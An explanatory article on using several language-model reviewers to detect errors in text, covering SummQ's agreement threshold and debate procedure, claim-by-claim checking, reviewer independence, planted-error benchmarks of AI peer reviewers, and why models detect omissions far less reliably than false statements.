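# Error detection by several LLM reviewers, with agreement thresholds and debate over contested issues

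## The review procedure: independent review, agreement and debate

Error detection by several LLM reviewers checks a text with more than one large language model (LLM). Each model reads the same text, usually beside the source it draws on, and lists the faults it finds. A fault listed by at least two models counts as an error. If only one model lists it, the models debate it and vote. The procedure is meant to catch more errors than a single model would, and to filter out baseless complaints through agreement and voting.

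Recent models still make errors that such a check could catch. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human annotators rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source. But they found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent, so the remaining errors occur in text that reads well.

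### An invented case

A model's summary of a drug trial report contains three errors: it gives the trial's end date as March 2021 instead of March 2019, leaves out the caveat that the results hold only for patients under 65, and names the wrong hospital. Three reviewers check the summary against the report. Reviewers 1 and 2 point out the date, and Reviewer 3 alone points out the missing caveat. Reviewer 1 also objects to the number of patients, which is correct. No reviewer notices the wrong hospital.

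A reviewer is a language model instructed to read a text and list its faults. An issue is a fault that a reviewer alleges, whether or not it is real. The objection to the number of patients is a false alarm, meaning an issue about something that is not wrong. The missing caveat is an omission, meaning information from the source that the summary should have included. The date is an agreed issue, or consensus issue, because at least two reviewers raised it independently. The caveat and the number of patients are contested issues, because only one reviewer raised each. The agreement threshold, here two, is the number of reviewers who must raise an issue before the procedure accepts it without further checking.

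Two fractions measure how well the whole procedure works. Precision is the share of accepted issues that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that end up accepted as issues. If E is the set of real errors, omissions included, and I is the set of accepted issues, then precision is |I ∩ E| / |I| and recall is |I ∩ E| / |E|. In the invented case both depend on what happens to the two contested issues:

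| Contested issues accepted | Full list of accepted issues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | date | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Both | date, caveat, number of patients | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only the caveat | date, caveat | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Only the number of patients | date, number of patients | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A debate that reaches the wrong result, as in the last row, is worse than discarding both issues without debate, because recall is the same and precision is lower. Recall is at most two thirds in every row because no reviewer raised the hospital error, and debate cannot add it.

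### The reviewer algorithm in SummQ

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in full in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, as part of SummQ, a system for summarising long documents. The paper came out in September 2025 and was accepted as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026. The debate step has a precedent in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, in which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, mainly with three copies and two rounds. SummQ uses debate more narrowly, to rule on alleged faults.

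In SummQ, one group of models writes the summary and another group reviews it. Other models write and review a quiz on the document, and an "examinee" model tries to answer it from the summary alone. The reviewers send their list of issues to the writers, who produce a new draft. The cycle ends when the reviewers and the examinee report no more issues or the system reaches its limit on drafts.

The review has four phases. In the first, each of n reviewers r₁, …, rₙ compares the summary with the source document and produces a set of annotations, Aᵢ, without seeing the other reviewers' annotations.

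The second phase sorts the issues by counting heads. M is the set of agreed issues and C the set of contested ones:

M = { a ∈ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ : |{ i : a ∈ Aᵢ }| ≥ 2 }

C = { a ∈ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ : |{ i : a ∈ Aᵢ }| < 2 }

Every issue in the union comes from at least one reviewer, so "fewer than two" means exactly one. The notation also requires two reviewers' complaints about the same fault to be the same element of a set. But reviewers write sentences, and the printed algorithm has no step for deciding whether "wrong end date" and "the trial did not run until 2021" describe the same fault.

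The third phase takes up each contested issue c in turn. All the reviewers, including those who did not raise it, argue for or against it with evidence from the document and the summary, for a set number of debate rounds. A majority vote follows. K is the set of contested issues that the majority finds valid:

K = { c ∈ C : the majority votes that c is valid }

In the fourth phase, the algorithm returns the union of the two groups, I = M ∪ K, to the writers. The agreed issues in M are included without a vote.

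How strict these rules are depends on the number of reviewers. With n = 1, the reviewer can never meet the threshold, so M is always empty, every issue is contested, and the reviewer votes only on issues it raised itself. With two reviewers, an issue is agreed only if both raise it, and the vote on a contested issue can end in a one-to-one tie, for which the algorithm has no rule. With three, a reviewer who raises an issue alone and continues to support it needs one more vote for the issue to be accepted. Every accepted issue then has the support of at least two of the three reviewers. An agreed issue differs from an accepted contested one in that the second reviewer found the fault independently instead of endorsing it when asked.

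With five reviewers, an issue that two of them raise is accepted without a vote, even if the other three would have rejected it, while an issue that only one raises needs three votes. Accepting an issue because two reviewers agree is lenient, and it is safe only if correlated errors, where reviewers make the same mistake, are rare.

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reviews computer science manuscripts before submission, also with three reviewers by default. The system merges duplicate issues, then routes each one by a fixed rule based on its type and severity rather than on how many reviewers raised it. Mechanical and minor issues go through a process that uses little compute. Contestable major ones go to a trial, in which one side defends the manuscript and a jury of models gives the verdict by quorum and majority. PaperJury therefore uses the most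 compute where a wrong first judgement would do the most damage, whereas SummQ uses it on any issue that only one reviewer raised, even a complaint about wording.

### The reviewers' instructions

The prompts in the appendix of the SummQ paper show how much of this reaches the models. The review prompt sets four conditions for a summary:

- it contains at least 90% of the key facts that the quiz questions call for;
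- it has no hallucinations or contradictions;
- it stays within 25% of the source's length, or within 500 words;
- its language is precise and coherent.

If a reviewer finds that the summary meets all four criteria, it replies only with the word PASS. Otherwise it writes one line per problem, giving a category (coverage, faithfulness, brevity or clarity) and a short description. It does not have to quote the source or say where in the summary the problem is. This keeps the lists short, but provides little information for deciding whether two reviewers have reported the same problem or whether a problem is real.

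The debate prompt describes the task as a "one-turn debate" about an alleged issue and requires a one-line reply of KEEP or DISCARD with a brief justification. It supplies the document, the quiz questions, the summary and the issue but, surprisingly, has no field for the other reviewers' arguments. The appendix has no separate voting prompt, so the KEEP and DISCARD lines are presumably the votes.

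In the debate rounds that Du and colleagues ran, each model sees the others' answers and then answers again. Going by the printed prompt, the three reviewers in a single round of SummQ each give a verdict and a reason without first reading the others' reasons, so "second opinion" would be a more accurate name for it than "debate".

A second opinion can still be useful. In the invented case, reviewers 1 and 2 missed the caveat when they had to search the whole summary. Once they are shown the caveat, they only have to look it up in the report. However, they don't see reviewer 3's argument for it, and the other reviewers can't answer reviewer 1's argument for the false alarm.

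### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues ran SummQ mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. By default, each component has three agents (three summary writers, three summary reviewers and so on), the system runs up to three cycles of drafting and review, and there is one debate round. The main results therefore don't cover debates of several rounds. A cheaper version has one agent per component, so the agreement threshold has no effect.

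Their main measure is word overlap. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a set of scores based on how many words and word sequences a machine summary shares with human summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. If the human summary has "the trial ended in March 2019" and the machine summary has "the trial ended in March 2021", five of the six words match and ROUGE-1 is 83.

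The ROUGE-1 results on three collections of long documents were as follows:

| | MENSA (film scripts) | BookSum (books) | GovReport (government reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a plain prompt | 37.38 | 23.98 | 41.52 |
| SummQ, one agent per component | 39.30 | 33.33 | 48.71 |
| SummQ, three agents per component | 41.58 | 44.62 | 52.79 |

A team of GPT-4o agents beat the newer GPT-5 working alone. On GovReport, older models trained for that task still scored higher, and the best of them reached 57.50.

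The scores for different numbers of cycles give a rough estimate of how much of this comes from reviewing. As the algorithm is written, reviewers see the first draft only after it is finished, so a run of one cycle returns an unreviewed summary. On MENSA, one cycle scored 38.14. Two cycles, with one round of feedback between them, scored 40.55, and three scored 41.58. A fourth and fifth cycle made little difference (41.62 and 41.53). Feedback from the reviewers and the quiz, together with the extra drafting, therefore raised the score by about three and a half points.

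The change was smaller when GPT-5 judged pairs of summaries. SummQ's win rate against plain GPT-4o rose from 77% after the first cycle to 80% after the third. Most of that advantage existed before the reviewers' first comments could have any effect.

A larger problem is that ROUGE barely responds to the errors reviewers are meant to find. Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, took the human-written summaries of MENSA and had a model put a factual error into every sentence by swapping a few words. ROUGE-L, a related score that rewards matching word order, fell only from 100 to 81.61, while a score that checks each fact against the script fell from 95.42 to 40.81. They also found a slightly negative correlation (−0.20) between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of factual accuracy on a collection of book summaries. *Consistency Evaluation of News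 Article Summaries* (2025) also finds that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, the other automatic score in the SummQ paper, can detect factual inconsistencies. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words.

A higher ROUGE score after review may reflect good reviewing, but it may also reflect reviewers who mostly ask for more material. The score doesn't measure whether a given issue was real, so it yields neither precision nor recall. A direct test has to score the issues themselves. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this by planting errors in real scientific papers, counting how many of them each AI review catches, and counting false alarms on clean copies. The scoring is still hard. Three judge models classified each complaint about a clean copy as a real flaw, a false alarm or ambiguous, and on astrophysics papers the correlations between pairs of judges were only 0.32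 to 0.58.

The experiment closest to the reviewer algorithm changes one component of SummQ at a time. With one agent in each role, ROUGE-1 on MENSA is 39.30. Using three summary reviewers instead of one raises it to 41.20. This gain of 1.90 points is the largest from any single component, ahead of three quiz reviewers (1.51), three summary writers (1.42) and three quiz writers (1.10). Tripling all four together adds only 2.28 points, so the separate gains overlap heavily.

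The pattern is different for BERTScore. Three summary reviewers barely raise it, from 61.84 to 61.99, while three summary writers raise it to 62.53. The paper reports no error bars for these figures, and the full MENSA test set that Jeong and colleagues used has 50 scripts, so small differences are not very reliable.

Even if the gain in ROUGE-1 is real, its cause is unclear, because going from one reviewer to three changes several things at once. Three reviewers raise more issues, some of those become agreed issues, and issues raised by only one reviewer go to a vote among three models instead of one. Separating these effects would take four arms, each with three reviewers: one passes on every issue, one passes on only the agreed issues, one adds a plain vote on the contested issues, and one adds a real exchange of arguments before the vote. Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison,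 so their results support using three reviewers in a system like SummQ but don't show whether a threshold of two, or a debate, is the right way to combine what the three find.

The same caution applies to the results with different numbers of agents. ROUGE-1 on MENSA rises from 39.30 with one agent per component to 40.49 with two, 41.58 with three, 41.81 with four and 42.52 with five. In these runs, the numbers of writers and reviewers increase together, and the threshold stays at two throughout.

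Mixing models helps SummQ less than the first comparison suggests. With three different models in each component, SummQ scored between 48.06 and 49.42 on MENSA, against 41.58 with three copies of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues credit the models' complementary strengths, but the mixtures add GPT-4.1, o3 or GPT-5 to GPT-4o, and a stronger model would help with or without variety. With GPT-4.1 alone, SummQ scored 49.17, higher than two of the three mixtures and 0.25 points below the best. The evidence for variety is stronger on the other scores. BERTScore was 63.42 to 64.42 for the mixtures, 62.76 for GPT-4o alone and 60.95 for GPT-4.1 alone. But the writers changed along with the reviewers in all these comparisons, so the results don't isolate the value of a mixed review panel.

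Five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 recent papers on language processing, and preferred SummQ's to GPT-4o's in 88% of comparisons and to o3's in 82%. Length explains part of this preference. SummQ's summaries averaged 2,084 words, against 982 for GPT-4o and 1,450 for o3. After GPT-4o shortened SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, the preference dropped to 65% over GPT-4o and 60% over o3. Length can also inflate ROUGE scores. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes that the version that measures recall may not penalise a summary for being too long. The students were to consider factuality, informativeness and coherence, but they gave only one overall choice per pair, so we cannot tell from their choices whether the reviewed summaries contained fewer errors.

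Repeatedly reading the source document makes SummQ expensive. On MENSA, a plain GPT-4o prompt cost $0.18 per document, while SummQ cost $1.95 with one agent per component and $14.45 with three, about eighty times as much as the plain prompt. Nearly all the tokens (the word fragments that models process) are input, with 3.3 million per document against about 25,000 of output. The prompts for writing, reviewing and voting all include the entire source document, so the models read each script the equivalent of about eighty times.

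The published costs do not list the debate separately. If the reviewers debate contested issues one at a time, as the algorithm specifies, each issue requires three more readings of the document, which would cost roughly 50 cents at the plain prompt's rate. Batching the issues would reduce this cost, and the debate prompt has a field for "Issues" in the plural, although it calls for a single KEEP or DISCARD line in reply.

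## How a single reviewer finds factual errors

In the first phase, each reviewer picks out statements to check, compares them with evidence and writes down what it finds wrong. The number of real errors that reach the agreement count and the debate depends on this phase.

### What the reviewer receives

A reviewer usually receives the text, the source and instructions on what to look for. How many errors it finds depends a good deal on how the instructions are worded. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the statements about figures against the figures. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described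 figures, so a reviewer's claim to have checked something is weak evidence that it did.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the November 2026 benchmark of scientific papers with planted errors, compared three prompts. On machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% of the errors with a 27-word prompt asking for a referee report, 66% with a 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error and gave examples, and 72% with nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions. Most of the gain came from naming the kinds of error. But on clean copies of astrophysics papers, 17% to 27% of single models' complaints were false with the 471-word prompt, compared with 1% to 9% with the shortest prompt and 3% to 6% with the longest. Listing error types without explaining how to confirm them may lead models to report doubtful cases.

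SummQ's review prompt doesn't mention numbers, dates or names.

### Splitting the text into claims

The simplest reviewer reads the whole text in one pass and reports whatever looks wrong. A reviewer can instead split the text into claims and check each one. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about financial documents, gives the main reason for splitting, which is that an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative.

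Suppose the drug trial summary says that the trial "ended in March 2021, enrolled 412 patients and halved relapses in those who finished treatment". That sentence makes three claims, and only the date is wrong. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes one way to check them:

1. Split the text into sentences, and have a model break each sentence into claims that make sense on their own. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and qualifiers, because "halved relapses" is a different claim without "in those who finished treatment". It doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.
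2. Compare each claim with the source, one chunk at a time, looking for support or conflict.
3. Check the claim again against the full source, using the first verdict only as a hint.

The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also starts with a selection step that drops sentences containing nothing verifiable.

Models split text into claims fairly reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that needed surrounding context. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages. Splitting too finely is a bigger risk, because a fragment may no longer contain enough information to be true or false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore rechecks each fragment with the full claim as context.

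*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) measured how much splitting helps, using database queries instead of prose. A model that judged each query as a whole caught 61 of 243 incorrect queries. When it judged them part by part, it caught 97, with only two more false rejections. Splitting requires more judgements, so the study also tested whole-query judging with the same number of judgements, which caught 83. The extra judgements therefore account for 22 of the 36 additional catches, and splitting accounts for the other 14.

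Splitting can also make a checker worse overall. With another checking method in the same experiment, splitting increased the number of incorrect queries caught to 220 of 243, but it also increased false rejections from 33 to 46. Balanced accuracy, which weighs both kinds of mistake equally, fell from 60.5% to 57.4%. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar trade-off on news summaries. Checking a whole summary at once gave a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.517, while a claim-by-claim system often reached a recall of 0.95 or more at lower precision.

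Precision should fall somewhat, because each extra check can produce a false alarm. If a text contains k correct claims and the reviewer wrongly objects to each with independent probability f, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 50 correct claims and a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, that is 64%.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses errors in claims that the reviewer never selects. Skepthical, a reviewer built by the benchmark's creators, has separate modules for citations, numbers and mathematics, alongside models that read the whole paper. On the astrophysics papers, the citation module accounted for only 11 of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical identified, the numbers module for 27 of 36 numerical errors, and the mathematics module for 7 of 31 mathematical errors. When the citation or numbers module missed an error, it was usually because the module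 had not selected the claim for checking. An open-ended reading is therefore still useful alongside the individual checks.

### Evidence and memory

In a grounded check, the reviewer compares a claim with a document. Without a document, it relies on what the model remembers from training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested several models on three collections of claims, with and without the relevant evidence. Every model did better than chance from memory alone. Evidence raised every model's accuracy, by up to 20 percentage points on one collection but only modestly on another. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that even models with reasoning and web search need selected evidence to check political claims reliably.

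A reviewer's memory is least useful for obscure facts. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. The sources confirmed 68.4% of the claims, but were inconclusive for another 30.5%. If a reviewer bases an objection on a remembered fact that these sources can't confirm or refute, the objection may be right, but nobody can verify it without better sources.

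In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, access to the cited papers helped more with finding citation errors in astrophysics than in machine learning. Skepthical downloads the cited papers and compares them with what the manuscript says about them. On astrophysics it found 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. On machine learning it found 53%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found 58% from memory with the longest prompt. The fields differ partly because general knowledge of the field was enough to reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better.

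Giving a reviewer access to documents does not ensure that it opens them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download cited papers during the astrophysics test but never did. SummQ avoids this problem by putting the source in the prompt, though a reviewer can still overlook parts of it.

### What an issue should contain

A reviewer that has to quote its evidence must at least find a relevant passage. For the wrong date in the drug trial summary, a usable issue might read:

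- **Passage:** "ended in March 2021"
- **Alleged fault:** the year is wrong
- **Evidence:** the trial report says "the trial ended in March 2019"
- **Severity:** major

The passage and the alleged fault help establish whether two reviewers have found the same error. Other reviewers can check the evidence in a debate, and the severity helps determine how much checking an issue deserves.

A program can check whether quotations are exact without using another model. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns public documents into professional analysis tasks. About 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the source, and the system rejected them automatically. Skepthical adds a check for numbers, in which two models from different developers each quote at least eight consecutive words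 around a number, and the program keeps only the statements on which they agree. A third model then reads the number from the quotation without seeing what the first two reported. This catches misread and invented numbers, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the complaint.

### Keeping reviewers independent

Agreement between reviewers is informative only if each found the fault independently. Each reviewer therefore needs its own session, containing the text, the source and the instructions, but not another reviewer's list of faults or the conversation that produced the text.

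*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A second review in the same session, with the first review visible, had a precision of 21.0% and a recall of 22.7%. A review in a fresh session, with only the text visible, reached 31.5% and 27.1%, but was not significantly better than a single review in the original session. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing a reviewer an earlier review than for using a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which models checked work in stages, and the later stages only confirmed the conclusions they could see.

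Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their system, one agent writes an analysis and a second derives conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's answer. The researchers took 133 defects found by comparing the two agents' conclusions and gave the uncorrected analyses to two inspectors. The second inspector also saw the first one's report. The inspectors found 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%. They often missed cases where the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported a different answer. The sample includes only defects that the comparison caught, so it can't show whether the inspectors would have found defects that the comparison missed. Reviewers in SummQ work independently of one another, but they all read the summary they are checking, so a plausible summary could mislead them all in the same way.

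In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro read 28 recently updated cancer guidelines from German-speaking countries and listed suspected errors. GPT o4-mini-high then received each list to verify and filter, so its review was not independent of Gemini's. Finally, the researchers checked the flagged errors by hand.

The two models found a median of 16.5 errors of language and form per guideline, including misspelt names of chemotherapy protocols. They also found factual inconsistencies in most guidelines. One was a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which could lead doctors to classify a high-risk leukaemia patient as low-risk. The study rated several errors as moderate and none as severe. The models cost less than $0.50 per guideline, and checking their results took 10 to 15 minutes.

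This method found real errors that human review had missed, and it did so with few resources. But nobody re-read the full guidelines for errors the models had missed, so the recall is unknown. The design also can't separate the two models' contributions or rule out that Gemini's list influenced GPT's judgement. An issue that passes the filter was found by one model and endorsed by the other, so it is more like a contested issue that won a vote than an agreed issue.

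### Planted errors and clean copies

To measure recall, researchers need to know which errors a text contains, so they often plant them. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors that undermine key claims in research papers, producing 713 test cases. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

Counting only detected errors rewards a reviewer that objects to everything. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected errors at the highest rate but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3.

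*Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each paper appears once without planted errors and three times with four planted errors per copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between sections. Each field therefore has 15 clean copies and 45 with errors. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so astrophysics has 177 planted errors and machine learning has 180.

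The errors also range in severity from subtle, such as a change in a number's second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to 115.

The table gives the percentage of planted errors found and, in the last column, the percentage of complaints about clean copies that were false. In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. "Short" is the 27-word prompt and "long" is the prompt of nearly 6,000 words.

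| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 | 1 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5, short | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 | 7 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5 / 12 |
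| GPT-5.5, long | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3 / 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 | 6 / 23 |
| Claude Code, short | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 | 7 / 7 |
| Claude Code, long | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 4 / 7 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 3 / 4 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – | under 9 / – |
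| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 | – |

The choice of model matters most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two reviewers in the table, small open-weight models trained for reviewing, found almost no errors and had the highest false-alarm rates.

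Skepthical's advantage is less clear than it looks in the astrophysics column. With the 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, not significantly below Skepthical's 71%. But 17% of GPT-5.5's complaints about clean copies were false, against 3% of Skepthical's. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 for a single model with that prompt.

The false-alarm rate is a share of all complaints, so it can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false alarms. On machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9 and its total complaints from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. These figures need some caution because the benchmark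 used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false.

Judging whether a reviewer found a planted error is much easier than judging whether an extra complaint is spurious. To identify detections, a panel of three judge models compared each review with a record of the planted errors. Correlations between pairs of judges were 0.90 to 0.93. One of the researchers judged 132 of the same cases without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

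The judges agreed poorly on general complaints about clean copies, both in machine learning (0.37 to 0.53) and in astrophysics (0.32 to 0.58). A clean copy is a real paper that may have faults of its own, and the judges had no answer key for deciding whether a complaint described a small but real problem or none at all. The researchers did not check these verdicts against a human's. The detection rates are therefore more trustworthy than the false-alarm rates.

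Measured precision also depends on how false alarms are counted. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song counted every complaint that did not match a planted error as false, which helps explain why precision was only 31.5% even in the fresh session. Some of those complaints may have been about real errors that nobody had planted.

### Newer models and human experts

The models in that benchmark are no longer the newest. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 finance tasks that human experts had also reviewed. Each task consisted of a question, a reference answer and scoring rules, and the reviewers could consult the source documents. The experts had confirmed problems in five tasks:

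| Model | Tasks flagged | Confirmed problems found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | 5 of 5 | 9 | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 5 of 5 | 7 | 42% | 100% |

In most of the false alarms, the models treated equivalent wording, or an ordinary requirement on precision or format, as unfair. In others, they overlooked a limit that the question had already set. Almost all the flags concerned the fairness of the scoring, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well these models find factual errors. Five problems are also too few to estimate recall reliably, and the experts may have missed others.

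The human experts did not agree closely either. In the full set of 186 finance tasks, two experts flagged 15 tasks between them, but only four in common. One expert then re-examined all 15 against the sources and confirmed problems in 12.

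## Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the text under review. A reviewer can catch the wrong end date in the drug trial summary by comparing "March 2021" with the trial report. But the reviewer can check every claim in the summary without noticing that it omits the caveat about patients under 65. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the report, decide that the summary needs the caveat, and then search the whole summary for it.

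Language models struggle to find omissions even on a very simple task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.2%. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models tested this way scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

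Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism, which weighs the relevance of each piece of input and has nothing to weigh where a line is gone. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because showing where the gaps are would help any reader. The models date from early 2025, and the test covers only deleted lines, not missing ideas.

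*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Models reviewing lists of acceptable answers detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. If reviewers mainly catch wrong content, revision removes false statements but leaves most omissions in place.

In the same study, Qwen2.5 models were much better at judging whether a given word belonged on a list (F1 of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on model size) than at writing out the whole list (0.26 to 0.48). This is more encouraging for contested issues, because once one reviewer has named a missing fact, the others have the easier task of judging whether it belongs. The Qwen2.5 models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, its gap between the two tasks nearly disappeared on lists defined by a simple rule, but no simple rule determines which facts a summary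 should include.

### An experiment with clinical notes

AI scribes turn a recorded medical consultation into a clinical note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can detect these omissions. The judges read the transcript and the note, and most give the whole note a verdict or score instead of listing issues. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools.

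The researchers first needed notes with a known omission. They could not simply use clinicians' notes as the correct versions, because all 98 that they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. They built the test in five steps:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and three further model calls checked the list. On consultations that already had a human-written list, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts.
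2. Models corrected each note against the transcript and the list, which produced the clean copy.
3. One model located every passage in the clean copy that stated a given fact, and another checked the locations. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.
4. A program deleted either all of these passages or only the main one, and a model repaired the grammar where necessary.
5. Two models from different families checked that the right passages were gone, that no other fact had disappeared with them and that the note still read naturally. A third call settled disagreements.

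Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed the last step, compared with 114 of 151 attempts to remove just the main statement of it. Often the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the note read as if something had been cut. The researchers discarded the failed attempts.

The finished set has 500 pairs, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. The evaluation used 495 pairs because the researchers had already used the other five consultations while developing prompts.

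The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean copy, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, varying whether the judge checks only faithfulness to the transcript or completeness too, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they call it once or eight times. Each cell below gives the result for one call, then for eight.

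| Design | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no | 0.875 / 0.904 | 0.500 / 0.509 | 9.6% / 9.6% | 8.9% / 7.4% |
| Faithfulness, score | 0.911 / 0.944 | 0.549 / 0.582 | 1.0% / 2.4% | 1.5% / 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no | 0.792 / 0.869 | 0.539 / 0.591 | 40.3% / 42.3% | 31.8% / 32.1% |
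| Faithfulness and completeness, score | 0.895 / 0.939 | 0.585 / 0.634 | 4.7% / 8.3% | 5.7% / 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the omission scores overstate performance in real use, where a judge has no clean copy for comparison. When notes were judged one at a time, no design flagged those with omissions reliably more often than clean ones at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

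All the pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier version of the test, as did 113 of the omissions, so the two groups are not perfectly matched. But counting only the newly built omissions slightly widened the best design's gap between the two kinds of error, from 0.305 to 0.329.

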